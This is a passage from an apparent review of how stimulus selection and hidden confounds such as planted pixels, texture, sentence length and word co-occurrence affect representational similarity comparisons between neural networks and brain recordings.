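Zeman and colleagues recorded fMRI responses from 15 people for Set A and 14 for Set B. From V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds differently to animals and objects, the fit of the shape model fell from 18% to 10% for Set A and from 18% to 4% for Set B. The fit of the category model rose from −6% to 40% for Set A and from 1% to 6% for Set B. In the front part, the category model fit significantly better than the shape model for Set A but not for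 Set B. Zeman and colleagues attribute the larger category effect in Set A to its having only two groups, animals and everything else, which give a stronger signal than Set B's six categories.

These results make it unlikely that the category effect is a by-product of the shapes that the volunteers judged. Texture could still explain it, because the design did not cross texture with category. Animals have fur, scales and faces whatever their outline, and Zeman and colleagues acknowledge that such networks rely on local features more than people do.

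He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, controlled more properties of the images. They used 16 kinds of animal and 16 kinds of tool, with half of the kinds in each category round and half elongated. They took 16 photographs of each kind and filtered them to keep either coarse or fine detail. By a descriptor much like that of Zeman and colleagues, two animals of the same shape were no more alike than an animal and a tool of that shape. Twenty people saw the images in the scanner. Category, shape and spatial frequency were all detectable in the areas that respond more strongly to one category than the other, but a classifier did best on category in nearly all of them. In the areas that respond more strongly to animals, a candidate model that grouped only the animals together correlated at 0.30 to 0.42 with the measured distances, at or near the noise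 ceiling. A second experiment with 20 different people and a different task replicated the main findings.

He and colleagues had chosen these areas because they respond more to one category than the other, which favored category over shape. They also concede that they could not entirely rule out non-visual differences between the shapes. For example, people may use round tools differently from elongated ones, in which case a shape model would partly capture differences in action.

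Whether a crossed set separates the models also depends on how the researcher measures them. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used 48 images of food, tools, other objects and animals, balanced for elongation. Hundreds of online volunteers picked the odd one out of three images at a time, with one group told to ignore shape and the other told to ignore the type of object. The matrices designed for type and elongation correlated at −0.02, but the matrices from the two groups' judgments correlated at 0.57. Volunteers told to ignore type still grouped the images partly by type, perhaps because animals share visible parts such as limbs.

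Ritchie and colleagues suspect that earlier crossed sets, including those Zeman and colleagues used, looked independent because of the arrangement task. People make broad groupings when they arrange dozens of images at once, but bring out finer differences when they choose among three. If Ritchie and colleagues are right, the 0.006 for Set B reflects the task as much as the images. In their own data, they partitioned the variance in three tool-selective brain areas among type, shape and a network layer. Type had by far the largest unique variance and shape almost none, but the models correlated at 0.57, so this does not show that shape plays no part.

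### Choosing among natural images

The features of real scenes are hard to vary independently in photographs, because a researcher can't photograph a beach with the layout of a forest. Groen and colleagues searched a large collection for scenes on which their three models, of functions, objects and network features, were only weakly correlated. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories, noted the lowest correlations between the models, and kept drawing until they found a set with lower ones. Each set had to contain equal numbers of indoor, urban and natural scenes. In the final set, the correlations between the models were only 0.23 to 0.26.

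Twenty people in the scanner saw photographs from these categories for half a second each while judging which arm of a small central cross was longer. On another day, they arranged the photographs on a screen by similarity, in whatever sense they liked. The table shows each model's unique variance as a percentage of the total variance the three models explained together. It includes an earlier online experiment with 311 categories, in which people judged whether two scenes belonged to the same category. Groen and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's data for the 30 categories they had chosen.

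| Data | Functions | Network features | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements, 30 categories | 37.6 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Online judgements, 311 categories | 45.2 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Online judgements, 30 categories | 42.8 | 28.0 | 0.003 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.3 | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| Occipital place area | 2.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |
| Medial place area | 41.5 | 38.7 | 3.2 |

Functions explained behaviour best, while network features best explained activity in two of the three brain areas that respond strongly to scenes. Results for the third, the medial place area, are inconclusive because the models explained little there and its geometry did not replicate across participants and photographs (a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the parahippocampal place area and 0.73 for the arrangements).

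Groen and colleagues considered whether people had paid too little attention to the scenes in the scanner. They scanned eight people, four of them new, who silently named each scene. Network features fit better in the parahippocampal and occipital place areas, but functions still added very little unique variance.

Selecting the stimuli reduced the variance shared between models but did not eliminate it. All three models shared 8.4% of the explained variance in the arrangements, compared with 27.4% in the online experiment, but pairs of models shared about another 24%. The label "network features" is also broad. The model used the seventh of AlexNet's eight layers, but when Groen and colleagues tested the others, the third did about as well in the parahippocampal place area, and middle layers did best in the occipital place area. They conclude that these areas may reflect visual features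 of intermediate complexity.

### Objects that look like animals

A third approach uses stimuli in which two cues that normally match are in conflict. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) assembled nine sets of three photographs, each showing an animal, an ordinary object and an object made to look like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The animacy model groups the lookalikes with the objects, while the appearance model groups them with the animals.

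The 27 images give 351 pairs. The models agree on the 108 pairs within a group and the 81 pairs of an animal and an ordinary object. They disagree on the other 162, which pair a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object. The models therefore agree on 54% of the pairs, close to what two unrelated models would reach, and their correlation is 0.07.

| Data | Appearance | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
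| Similarity arrangements by people | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19, last layer | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet, last layer | −0.01 | 0.55 |

In brain data from 16 people, by contrast, the appearance model fitted the ventral temporal cortex significantly better than the animacy model, and in the back part only appearance was significant. The result was the same whether people in the scanner were judging if each image showed a living animal or if it looked like one. The brain area thus grouped the cow mug with the cow even when people were reporting that the mug was not alive.

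The networks followed animacy, which is surprising because they receive only pixels and nobody had trained them to tell living things from others. But a cow mug shares its material, size and function with an ordinary mug, so in this set the animacy model is also a model of material. Bracci and colleagues found that each lookalike was closer to its matching object than to the other objects even in the raw pixels, and V1 showed the same pattern. There was no such link between the lookalikes and their matching animals. The data therefore cannot rule out that the networks may have picked up glazed surfaces or handles.

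The follow-up *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) tested what would make a network behave more like the brain. The last layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet correlated at 0.60 with a model that grouped lookalikes with objects and at 0.07 with one that grouped them with animals. Retraining the last two layers to put animals and lookalikes in one class and objects in another lowered the first correlation to 0.16 and raised the second to 0.57. It also raised the match to the front of the ventral temporal cortex from 0.08 to 0.18. Training the network to separate animals from objects without showing it lookalikes did not have this effect, nor did training it on faces and bodies, nor did several other changes, such as recurrent connections and a stronger preference for shape over texture.

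Duyck and colleagues suggest that people acquire the bias from growing up with toys and other objects that represent animals. Their experiment shows that such training is enough to produce the geometry in a network. However, the network's last layer had only two units, one per class, so the training imposed much of the geometry directly. The experiment does not test whether people acquire the bias in the same way.

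The model that best explains the responses can also change over time. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The earliest responses to lookalikes were very similar to those to animals, and weaker signals reflecting what the objects really were came later. fMRI is too slow to separate these stages, so a single fMRI matrix mixes them.

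### Images optimised for disagreement

Lookalikes require someone to guess where the models will differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for those differences instead. They wanted to know which of several networks best predicts how people classify images. Ordinary test images separate the networks poorly, because networks that do well on them must agree on most of them. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. On ordinary photographs, it would give much the same answers as a network that recognises the animals.

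The search begins with an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a score. Suppose the goal is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. The score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, and B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80. If B also classified the image as a 7, its low probability for a 3 would make the score close to 0. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the two models has made a wrong prediction.

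In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits. In the second, 60 people rated small photographs in ten categories. Each network's score was its average correlation with the ratings.

For the handwritten digits, the best model learned what images of each digit look like, instead of learning only to tell the digits apart. For the photographs, the best model was a network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. Neither reached the noise ceiling. When only the ordinary images were considered, networks trained only to classify did better on the digits than the model that had been best overall, and a classifier first trained on ImageNet did best on the photographs.

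When both models were ordinary classifiers, the search often produced images in which people saw no digit, so the ratings counted against both models and did little to separate them. The method also scales badly, because the number of searches grows with the number of pairs of models and pairs of classes. Golan and colleagues suggest sampling from these combinations.

Their method compares classifications, but two networks can give an image different labels and still have similar activation geometries, placing it at similar distances from the other images. The equivalent for geometries would be a pair of images that one candidate model places close together and the other far apart, such as the cow and the cow mug.

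### Natural or controlled stimuli

All these designs use fewer or stranger stimuli than a random sample of photographs would contain. Bracci and colleagues used nine sets of three stimuli. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) wanted to separate how easily an animal can be recognised by sight as an animal from how much it seems to think and feel. They kept 12 of 40 animals, which left 66 pairs. They found that each property explained an independent part of the differences in how the ventral temporal cortex responded to the animals.

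A small decorrelated set can estimate model weights as precisely as a much larger ordinary set. A correlation of 0.94 between two models multiplies the variance of a weight by 8.6, so a decorrelated set of 30 stimuli can match an ordinary set of about 90 if precision grows with the number of pairs, or about 260 if it grows with the number of stimuli. But a small set covers less of the variety in the world, and a search like that of Groen and colleagues deliberately picks unusual combinations. A set chosen this way violates the random-sampling assumption of the bootstrap that Schütt and colleagues recommend for generalising to new stimuli.

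The results may therefore hold only for the chosen set. In the online judgements in the table above, for example, the unique share of the network features was 7.1% over all 311 categories and 28.0% over the selected 30, even though the same people had made the same kind of judgement.

Part of this change is unavoidable. Suppose a network's squared distances are the sum of a semantic and a visual matrix, each with a variance of 1. If the two are uncorrelated across the stimuli, each uniquely explains 50% of the variance. If they correlate at 0.60, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.60 = 3.2, and each uniquely explains 0.64/3.2 = 20%, with the other 60% shared. The network is the same in both cases, and the regression would give both models a weight of 1. A decorrelated set is therefore better for finding out whether a network responds to a property at all. Measuring how much of the network's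 geometry the property accounts for in everyday images requires using those images and including the shared variance.

Low-level differences also remain after careful stimulus selection. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* tried to separate properties such as looking like an animal, moving and having agency. However, "being unpredictable" and "having mobility" both explained variance in V1, and "having agency" did so to a lesser extent. V1 responds mainly to local edges and contrast, so the images probably differed in simple visual ways that correlated with these properties. Checking V1, or an early layer of a network, is an easy way to test for such differences. Bracci and colleagues found no positive correlation with either of their models in V1, although their closer comparison of lookalikes and objects did reveal one.

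Another worry is that the brain or network may process strange stimuli in a special way. People took longer to judge the lookalikes than the animals or objects, and the ventral temporal cortex responded more strongly to the lookalikes. Golan and colleagues reply that unusual images are informative because they show what a model does when its training no longer guides it. They consider natural images a necessary but insufficient test. Their model rankings differed between the two kinds of image, so the best model depended on which kind was used. Duyck and colleagues point out that people have made animal-shaped pots and jewellery since prehistory, so lookalikes are also less artificial than synthesised images.

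The most basic objection to such stimulus sets is that the natural correlations may be part of what the network represents. Zeman and colleagues read earlier studies as evidence for a "feature-dependent categorical code", in which an area responds both to a category and to the visible features that usually go with it. If a network recognises animals by their limbs, eyes and fur, a set without these features removes what the network uses to represent the category. A category model that fails on that set may still succeed on ordinary photographs.

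The objection weakens negative results much more than positive ones. He and colleagues still found a strong category effect after matching coarse image features, so those features cannot be the whole explanation. If the effect had disappeared, the matching itself might have been the cause. Lookalikes avoid some of this difficulty because they keep the animal's features and change only what the thing is. The front of the ventral temporal cortex distinguished lookalikes from real animals, though much less than it distinguished either from ordinary objects. That small difference could reflect the category itself or the china and metal that lookalikes share with ordinary objects.

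## Confounds that nobody has modelled

Partial correlation and variance partitioning need a matrix for each rival explanation, and designing a controlled stimulus set requires knowing which properties to separate. He et al. matched coarse image features across animals and tools because they already suspected those features. None of these methods removes a property that nobody has suspected. If such a property is a second-order confound, the geometry will fit the favoured explanation because of the confound.

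In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, a preprint revised in 2023, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested how good such a false match can be. In four studies, they compared systems that they knew used different information. They describe a mimic effect, in which two systems that process their inputs in very different ways have similar geometries, and a modulation effect, in which the similarity between two systems' geometries changes with the stimuli although the systems stay the same.

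### Two functions on two datasets

Study 1 involves no learning. Each stimulus is a point on a plane, and two systems turn the points into responses. In the first system, the similarity of two responses is a radial-basis kernel, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the Euclidean distance between the points and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the second system, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the points as seen from the origin, so their distances from the origin don't matter.

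Each dataset has two clusters of 50 points. In the first dataset, the clusters centre on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are √98 ≈ 9.9 apart and have a cosine of 16/65 ≈ 0.25. Points in the same cluster are close together and lie in nearly the same direction. Both systems therefore produce high similarities within clusters and low ones between them, and the two similarity matrices correlate strongly. In the second dataset, the clusters centre on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The first system still separates the clusters but the second does not, so the matrices correlate only weakly.

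Mimicry is easy when the stimuli form two tight clusters, because the similarity matrix then contains little more than one distinction. Any two systems that tell the clusters apart will match. Ten categories have 45 distances between them, and two unrelated systems seem much less likely to agree on those.

### Networks that classify by one pixel

In Study 2, Dujmović and colleagues took VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They computed the median distance between each pair of classes in its last convolutional layer. Then they searched for ten positions in the image, one per class, whose pairwise distances had nearly the same rank order as the 45 class distances. The search drew positions at random, kept sets with a rank correlation above 0.70 and adjusted them until the correlation passed 0.90. If the network placed cats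 near dogs and far from ships, the cat position would be near the dog position and far from the ship position.

They changed one pixel in each image, at a position assigned to the image's class, and trained another network on the altered images. For comparison, they trained networks on images whose pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances. Each of the three conditions used ten different sets of positions.

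The networks' accuracy confirms that they relied on different information. The normally trained network did equally well with and without the added pixel. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly with it but performed near chance without it.

Dujmović and colleagues compared the geometries on 50 test images, the five in each class with the most typical activations. When the images lacked the pixel, all the pixel-trained networks had low similarity scores with the normally trained network. When the images included it, the network trained on the copied positions scored close to the noise ceiling, about as high as a second normally trained network would. The network trained on uncorrelated positions scored much lower, and the one trained on negatively correlated positions scored lower still.

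The match came from the arrangement of the pixels. Ordinary visual features left over from ImageNet pretraining don't explain it, even if only the final classification step relied on the pixel, because the networks in the comparison conditions had the same start and the same kind of training, and their scores fell. A convolutional layer keeps a coarse map of the image, so pixels at nearby positions probably excite overlapping sets of units, and the layer's distances then follow the distances between positions.

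### Matching brain recordings

Study 3 replaced the normally trained network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 images in eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats. The networks learned poorly from a single pixel with so few training images, so Dujmović and colleagues used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels instead. They trained the patch networks from scratch so that features learned from ImageNet could not explain a match with the recordings. The comparison network was trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images.

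When the patch positions copied the category distances in the macaque data, the patch network matched the macaque recordings about as well as the comparison network did. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.38 for the difference. This does not prove the two networks matched equally well, especially as the eight categories give only 28 distances. But the supplement also repeats the analysis for all 3,200 individual images, and there the patch network scored higher. When the positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances, the patch network's scores were significantly lower.

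In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers had to copy the target's geometry into the images. Nobody does this in natural images, and Study 4 shows that a confound doesn't require it. The study used 910 images in six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of categories. They put the pixels for the four animate categories closer to one another than to those for objects, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. They made five such arrangements and compared them with random ones.

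Dujmović and colleagues trained the networks on 818 images, then compared the networks' responses to the remaining 92 images with recordings from human inferior temporal cortex. The networks with hierarchical positions matched the human data as well as a normally trained network did (p = 0.65 for the difference). The networks with random positions scored significantly lower. Any property whose distances follow the category hierarchy could therefore produce the match. They argue that colour, texture and shape are likely to do so, because cats and dogs resemble each other in all three more than either resembles a ship.

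### Whether a control would have caught the pixel

Once someone suspects the pixel, a partial correlation can remove it. Suppose that a matrix of pixel positions correlates at 0.90 with a brain area's geometry. A network that uses only the pixel also correlates at 0.90 with the position matrix, and so at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 with the brain area. Now suppose that a second network also correlates at 0.81 with the brain area, but because it shares the area's features. Its correlation with the position matrix is then 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.73. The ordinary scores are identical, but the partial correlations given position are not:

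| Network | Ordinary correlation with the brain area | Partial, position measured exactly | Partial, position measured with reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the pixel | 0.81 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Shares the area's features | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The last column shows the effect of noise in the control. This noise makes a natural confound such as texture harder to remove than a planted pixel, because researchers can measure the pixel's position exactly but have no exact measure of texture.

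The usual controls would have missed the pixel. The most common low-level control is the pixel-by-pixel difference between images. On a blank background, two images with one white pixel each, at different positions, differ in exactly two pixels however far apart the white pixels are, so the control doesn't capture that distance. The correction for input similarity that Cui and colleagues use would fail for the same reason. Models of outline and texture would fail too, because a single pixel barely changes either.

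Cross-validation does not help because the held-out images contain the same confound. The pixel-trained networks classified these images perfectly. Dujmović and colleagues list counterbalancing and confound regression among the other usual methods, but say they know of no statistical method that completely eliminates confounds in complex images when the experimenter does not know what the confounds are.

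But researchers could have removed the pixel's effect, even without suspecting it, by comparing only the distances between images of the same category. Every image in a category had its pixel at the same position, so the pixel cannot explain why two cats evoke different responses. In Study 2, this restriction would leave 100 of the 1,225 pairs. It controls for every property that is constant within a category, but not for confounds that vary within categories, such as texture. It also removes the differences between categories, which many studies of inferior temporal cortex set out to explain.

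Dujmović and colleagues direct their criticism at comparisons between two complex systems, such as a network and a brain area. They consider RSA useful when researchers build the predicted matrix from a clear hypothesis, for example that an area responds to brightness. Such a matrix makes it clear what the researcher is testing, but an unsuspected property can still produce the fit. Suppose a single pixel on a ten-by-ten grid marks each of six image categories, at (4, 9) and (6, 9) for the two kinds of object, (4, 2) and (6, 2) for human and animal faces, and (2, 1) and (8, 1) for human and animal bodies. The distances between these six points correlate at 0.90 with a category matrix that separates animate from inanimate things. A network that only locates the pixel would therefore fit the animacy model very well, and controlling for outline and texture would not change the fit much.

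### How closely the pixel resembles natural confounds

The planted pixel differs from a natural confound in several ways, some of which make the demonstrations less worrying. Most importantly, the macaques and the people had seen the original images, without patches or pixels, because the recordings came from earlier experiments. The high scores in Studies 3 and 4 therefore come from comparing brain responses to one set of images with network responses to an altered set. When the networks received the images the macaques had seen, their scores were low, so a researcher who followed the standard procedure of showing both systems the same images would have rejected the patch network. Study 2 does not have this problem because both networks received the same images.

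The pixel is also an unusually strong cue because it identifies the category perfectly. The networks trained on it learned nothing else of use, so testing their accuracy on ordinary images would have revealed the problem. Networks in published comparisons can usually recognise objects in new photographs, so a natural confound would more likely account for part of a network's match with the brain, alongside features that the two really share.

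A natural confound, however, would be present in the images that both systems see, so testing on the original images would not expose it. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for one in the macaque dataset from Study 3. Its images show objects in various poses on randomly chosen backgrounds. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain responses, uses this dataset to measure how well networks model object recognition.

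Malhotra and Bowers used Brain-Score's own code to fit a linear regression that predicted the macaques' neural responses from a network's activations. They then tested the regression on 168 held-out pairs of images, with each pair showing the same object from the same viewpoint on two different backgrounds. The network received either the image that the macaques had seen, as a control, or the image with the other background. For the four networks they tested, the explained variance fell by more than half when the backgrounds differed.

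This is evidence of an unplanted influence on a published benchmark, but it is not a mimic effect. The experiment concerns regression, not RSA, and the backgrounds were random, so their distances had no reason to resemble those between the objects. The macaques also saw the backgrounds, so a network that predicts responses to them may be responding to the same thing as the brain. The result undermines the claim that the benchmark measures object recognition, which Malhotra and Bowers were challenging, but it does not show that the networks and the macaques use different features. Malhotra and Bowers suggest texture as another possible confound, because research has found that people recognise objects mainly by shape and most networks mainly by texture. A network's texture distances could then predict the brain's shape distances, which would be a true mimic effect, but their experiment did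 not test for this.

Dujmović and colleagues have made different claims about how common the problem is. In the abstract of the May 2022 version, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, they called the two effects "ubiquitous in current research", but the 2023 abstract omits this phrase. After Study 4 in the 2023 version, they call mistaken inferences about mechanism "not just possible but also probable", but they acknowledge in the discussion that their studies cannot show whether such confounds exist in current datasets or drive published results. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue in a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, that the confounds likely exist in current and past datasets.

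Study 4 makes it plausible that natural properties follow the category hierarchy closely enough to be a confound, but confirming this would require measuring those properties in the images and testing whether the networks rely on them.

### Replies from users of the method

Researchers who use RSA and related methods have replied mainly to a companion article, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, which disputes that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. Much like the preprint, it recommends running controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses instead of relying on how well networks predict responses to collections of photographs.

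Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Marieke Mur, who helped introduce RSA in 2008, each co-wrote a reply. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which Kriegeskorte co-wrote, argues that an ideal model should account for both natural conditions and designed experiments. On this view, neural networks have an advantage over psychological theories because they make predictions for any input, including the stimuli of a controlled experiment. *Neural networks need real-world behavior* (Li and Mur, 2023) agrees with the call for controlled experiments and suggests adding realistic tasks that go beyond naming images.

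Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, argue that networks change fast enough to succeed later where they fail today. They want models that explain as well as predict. These replies defend networks as a research programme, and both Golan, Taylor and colleagues and Li and Mur accept that photographs alone are not enough. The dispute is not about the narrower question of whether a high RSA score can come from an unsuspected confound.

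RSA has its own defence, based on how its users describe the distance matrix. Schütt and colleagues explain that if the noise is equal in all directions, the matrix captures the information any linear readout could extract from the responses. A pixel network that matched a brain area exactly would then really resemble it, because a linear readout could separate the same images equally well in both. The score would be correct about the geometry but would not show which property of the images produced it. (Dujmović and colleagues also discuss the philosophical question of whether sharing a geometry already means sharing content.) But this defence covers only the images tested, because removing the pixel confound would change the network's geometry and leave the brain area's the same.

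### What the recommended remedies can do

Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of datasets. Study 1 shows why this can work, since the match disappeared when the clusters moved. But other collections of ordinary photographs may keep the link between the confound and the property of interest, in which case testing on ten of them is nearly the same as repeating one test ten times.

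A match that disappears is also hard to interpret, because systems that do the same job can have different geometries. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If these coincide with the preferred directions, each stimulus excites one neuron, and the squared distance between any two responses is 2. If all the preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus excites two neurons, each with a response of 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli now excite one neuron in common, so the squared distance between their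 responses falls to 1, but it stays at 2 for opposite stimuli.

In both cases, a linear readout can recover the direction of the stimulus perfectly, so the shift makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images. Neither a low score nor a high one therefore proves whether two systems work alike.

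Targeted experiments, the second recommendation, are more informative because the researcher changes one property and leaves the rest alone. Dujmović and colleagues mention the controversial stimuli described earlier as one way to find useful images. The researcher must still decide what to change, but doesn't need a complete list of rival explanations. Placing objects on random backgrounds breaks the link between the object and every property of the background, including those nobody has named. A statistical control removes only the background properties that someone has measured. The backgrounds can still contribute to a total score, as Malhotra and Bowers found, but their contribution can no longer be mistaken for the object's. Properties such as fur are harder to assign at random.

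The third recommendation, to combine RSA with other measures, gives less protection because a confound in the images can affect every measure that uses the same responses to them. Some alternatives also have problems. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the ordinary, biased version of CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data, depending on the ratio of samples to features. In real brain data, shuffling which stimulus goes with which response also changed the biased score very little. A corrected version showed agreement only for the true pairing, so it would be a better addition than the biased one.

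Researchers also haven't settled how to combine different measures into one verdict. Ahlert et al. (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found that Brain-Score's method, a simple average, lets behavioural tests dominate the overall ranking. Behaviour explained 95.25% of the variance in the networks' overall scores, and predictions of neural responses explained 33.33% (the two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). Such an average would partly hide a confound that inflated only the neural scores, but would pass on almost in full one that inflated the behavioural scores.

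Finally, Dujmović and colleagues recommend that researchers describe a score as reflecting the similarity of two geometries, state which differences between the systems remain possible, and avoid general statements that the systems are similar. This takes no extra work and would prevent the mistake in Studies 2 to 4, but researchers who only change their wording still won't know which property is responsible for the score.

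*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, offers a stricter standard, under which agreement with data supports a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. By this standard, if a network trained on planted pixels scores as high as a normally trained network, the score cannot support the claim that the normal network recognises objects as the brain does. Researchers could train a planted-pixel network for their own images, using the category hierarchy as in Study 4, and report how much of the brain's geometry the normal network explains beyond what the planted-pixel network explains. The calculation would be the same as in Jozwik and colleagues' comparison of networks with human labels.

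## Meaning against position, length and word statistics in language models

Language has confounds nearly as simple as the planted pixel, but researchers can usually measure them by counting. A language model is a network trained to predict upcoming or missing words in text. When its activations seem to reflect meaning, they may instead reflect one of the properties in the table, which all tend to vary with meaning.

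| Rival to meaning | What researchers count | Why it varies with meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Words in the sentence | Complicated ideas take more words |
| Position | Place of a word in its sentence, or of a sentence in its passage | Passages introduce a topic first and add details later |
| Word rate | Words heard or read during one brain scan | More words usually carry more content |
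| Word frequency | How often a word occurs in a large body of text | General words are common and specific ones rare |
| Co-occurrence | Which words appear near each other | Related words appear in similar contexts |

Position, length and word statistics compete with meaning to explain both a language model's own geometry and its brain score, which measures how well a fitted linear map predicts brain responses from the model's activations. The arithmetic of variance partitioning is the same in both cases, but the data and predictors differ. For the geometry, the activations are the data and the hypotheses are the predictors. For the brain score, the brain responses are the data, and the activations become one predictor competing with position, length and word statistics.

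The two answers can differ because a fitted map can give a large weight to a feature that barely affects the geometry, such as weakly encoded sentence length. Conversely, a property that dominates the geometry adds nothing to the brain score if the brain area does not respond to it.

### Length and position in the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a response vector for every token. To compare sentences, researchers usually reduce these to one vector per sentence by summing them, averaging them or keeping only the last one. This choice can introduce a confound.

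*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) shows why longer sentences have larger summed activations in untrained copies of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 1,600 units. The weights in these copies are still random, but one step in the first layer lets positive numbers through almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones towards zero. Its outputs are therefore positive on average, so each token adds a small positive amount to the sum.

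Suppose a network that has learned nothing represents a sentence by summing its tokens' activations across 1,600 units. Each token adds 0.5 on average to every unit, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between tokens. Two sentences of nine tokens differ only through this random variation, so their squared distance averages 1,600 × 18 × 0.25 = 7,200. Sentences of six and twelve tokens also have 18 tokens between them, but their sums differ by an average of 3 in every unit. This adds 1,600 × 9 = 14,400, which makes their average squared distance 21,600, three times as large. The network's distances would therefore correlate with differences in sentence length. Averaging the tokens instead of summing them would remove most of the effect, because the average is about 0.5 whatever the length.

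Position affects GPT2-XL's activations directly, because the model adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. In an untrained copy these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The activations for the second sentences of two passages therefore resemble each other, whatever the sentences are about.

Training does not remove positional information. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) measured, layer by layer, how much each earlier word contributes to a model's prediction of the next word. In the early layers the contributions depended more on the type of word, while in the final layer they depended mainly on the word's position.

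Controlled sentences can separate meaning from position, length and word statistics. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so they match in length, word frequency and word counts. A distance between their activations could reflect either who chased whom or which animal comes first. Adding "The cat was chased by the dog" separates these possibilities, because it has the meaning of the first sentence and the animal order of the second. It is two words longer than both, so length cannot explain which of them its activations are closer to.

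### Calendar order from word counts

Co-occurrence is harder to rule out because it can reproduce geometries that look like knowledge of the world. GloVe, a widely used word embedding, is fitted to counts of how often words appear near each other. The dot product of two words' vectors roughly measures how strongly the words are associated in text.

Suppose that an embedding exactly reproduces invented associations between the four seasons. Each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons just before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. The squared distance between two words is the sum of their associations with themselves minus twice their association with each other. This is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 for neighbouring seasons and 2 + 2 − 0 = 4 for opposite ones, which matches the corners of a square. The seasons therefore form a ring in calendar order, even though the calculation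 used only associations between words. Twelve months would also form a ring if their association fell smoothly with the number of months between them. City names could form something like a map if those of nearby cities appeared together more often than those of distant cities.

A calendar model predicts a distance of 1 between neighbouring seasons and 2 between opposite ones. Both this model and the co-occurrence model correlate perfectly with these squared distances, so variance partitioning would count all the variance they explain as shared. Only pairs on which the two models disagree can separate them. Writers may often pair summer with winter as opposites. If that raised their association to 1.5, the squared distance between them would fall to 1, making them closer than neighbouring seasons, while the calendar model would still predict that they are the furthest apart.

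Co-occurrence differs from sentence length as a confound because it partly reflects meaning. If people mention June with July more often than with December, the counts contain information about the calendar, and a network that learned the counts has learned some of it. A co-occurrence baseline therefore tests the narrower claim that the model computes something the word counts do not provide. GloVe, for example, has one vector for "mouse", so it cannot separate the rodent from the computer device. If a language model consistently separates the two uses, its geometry contains something the baseline lacks.

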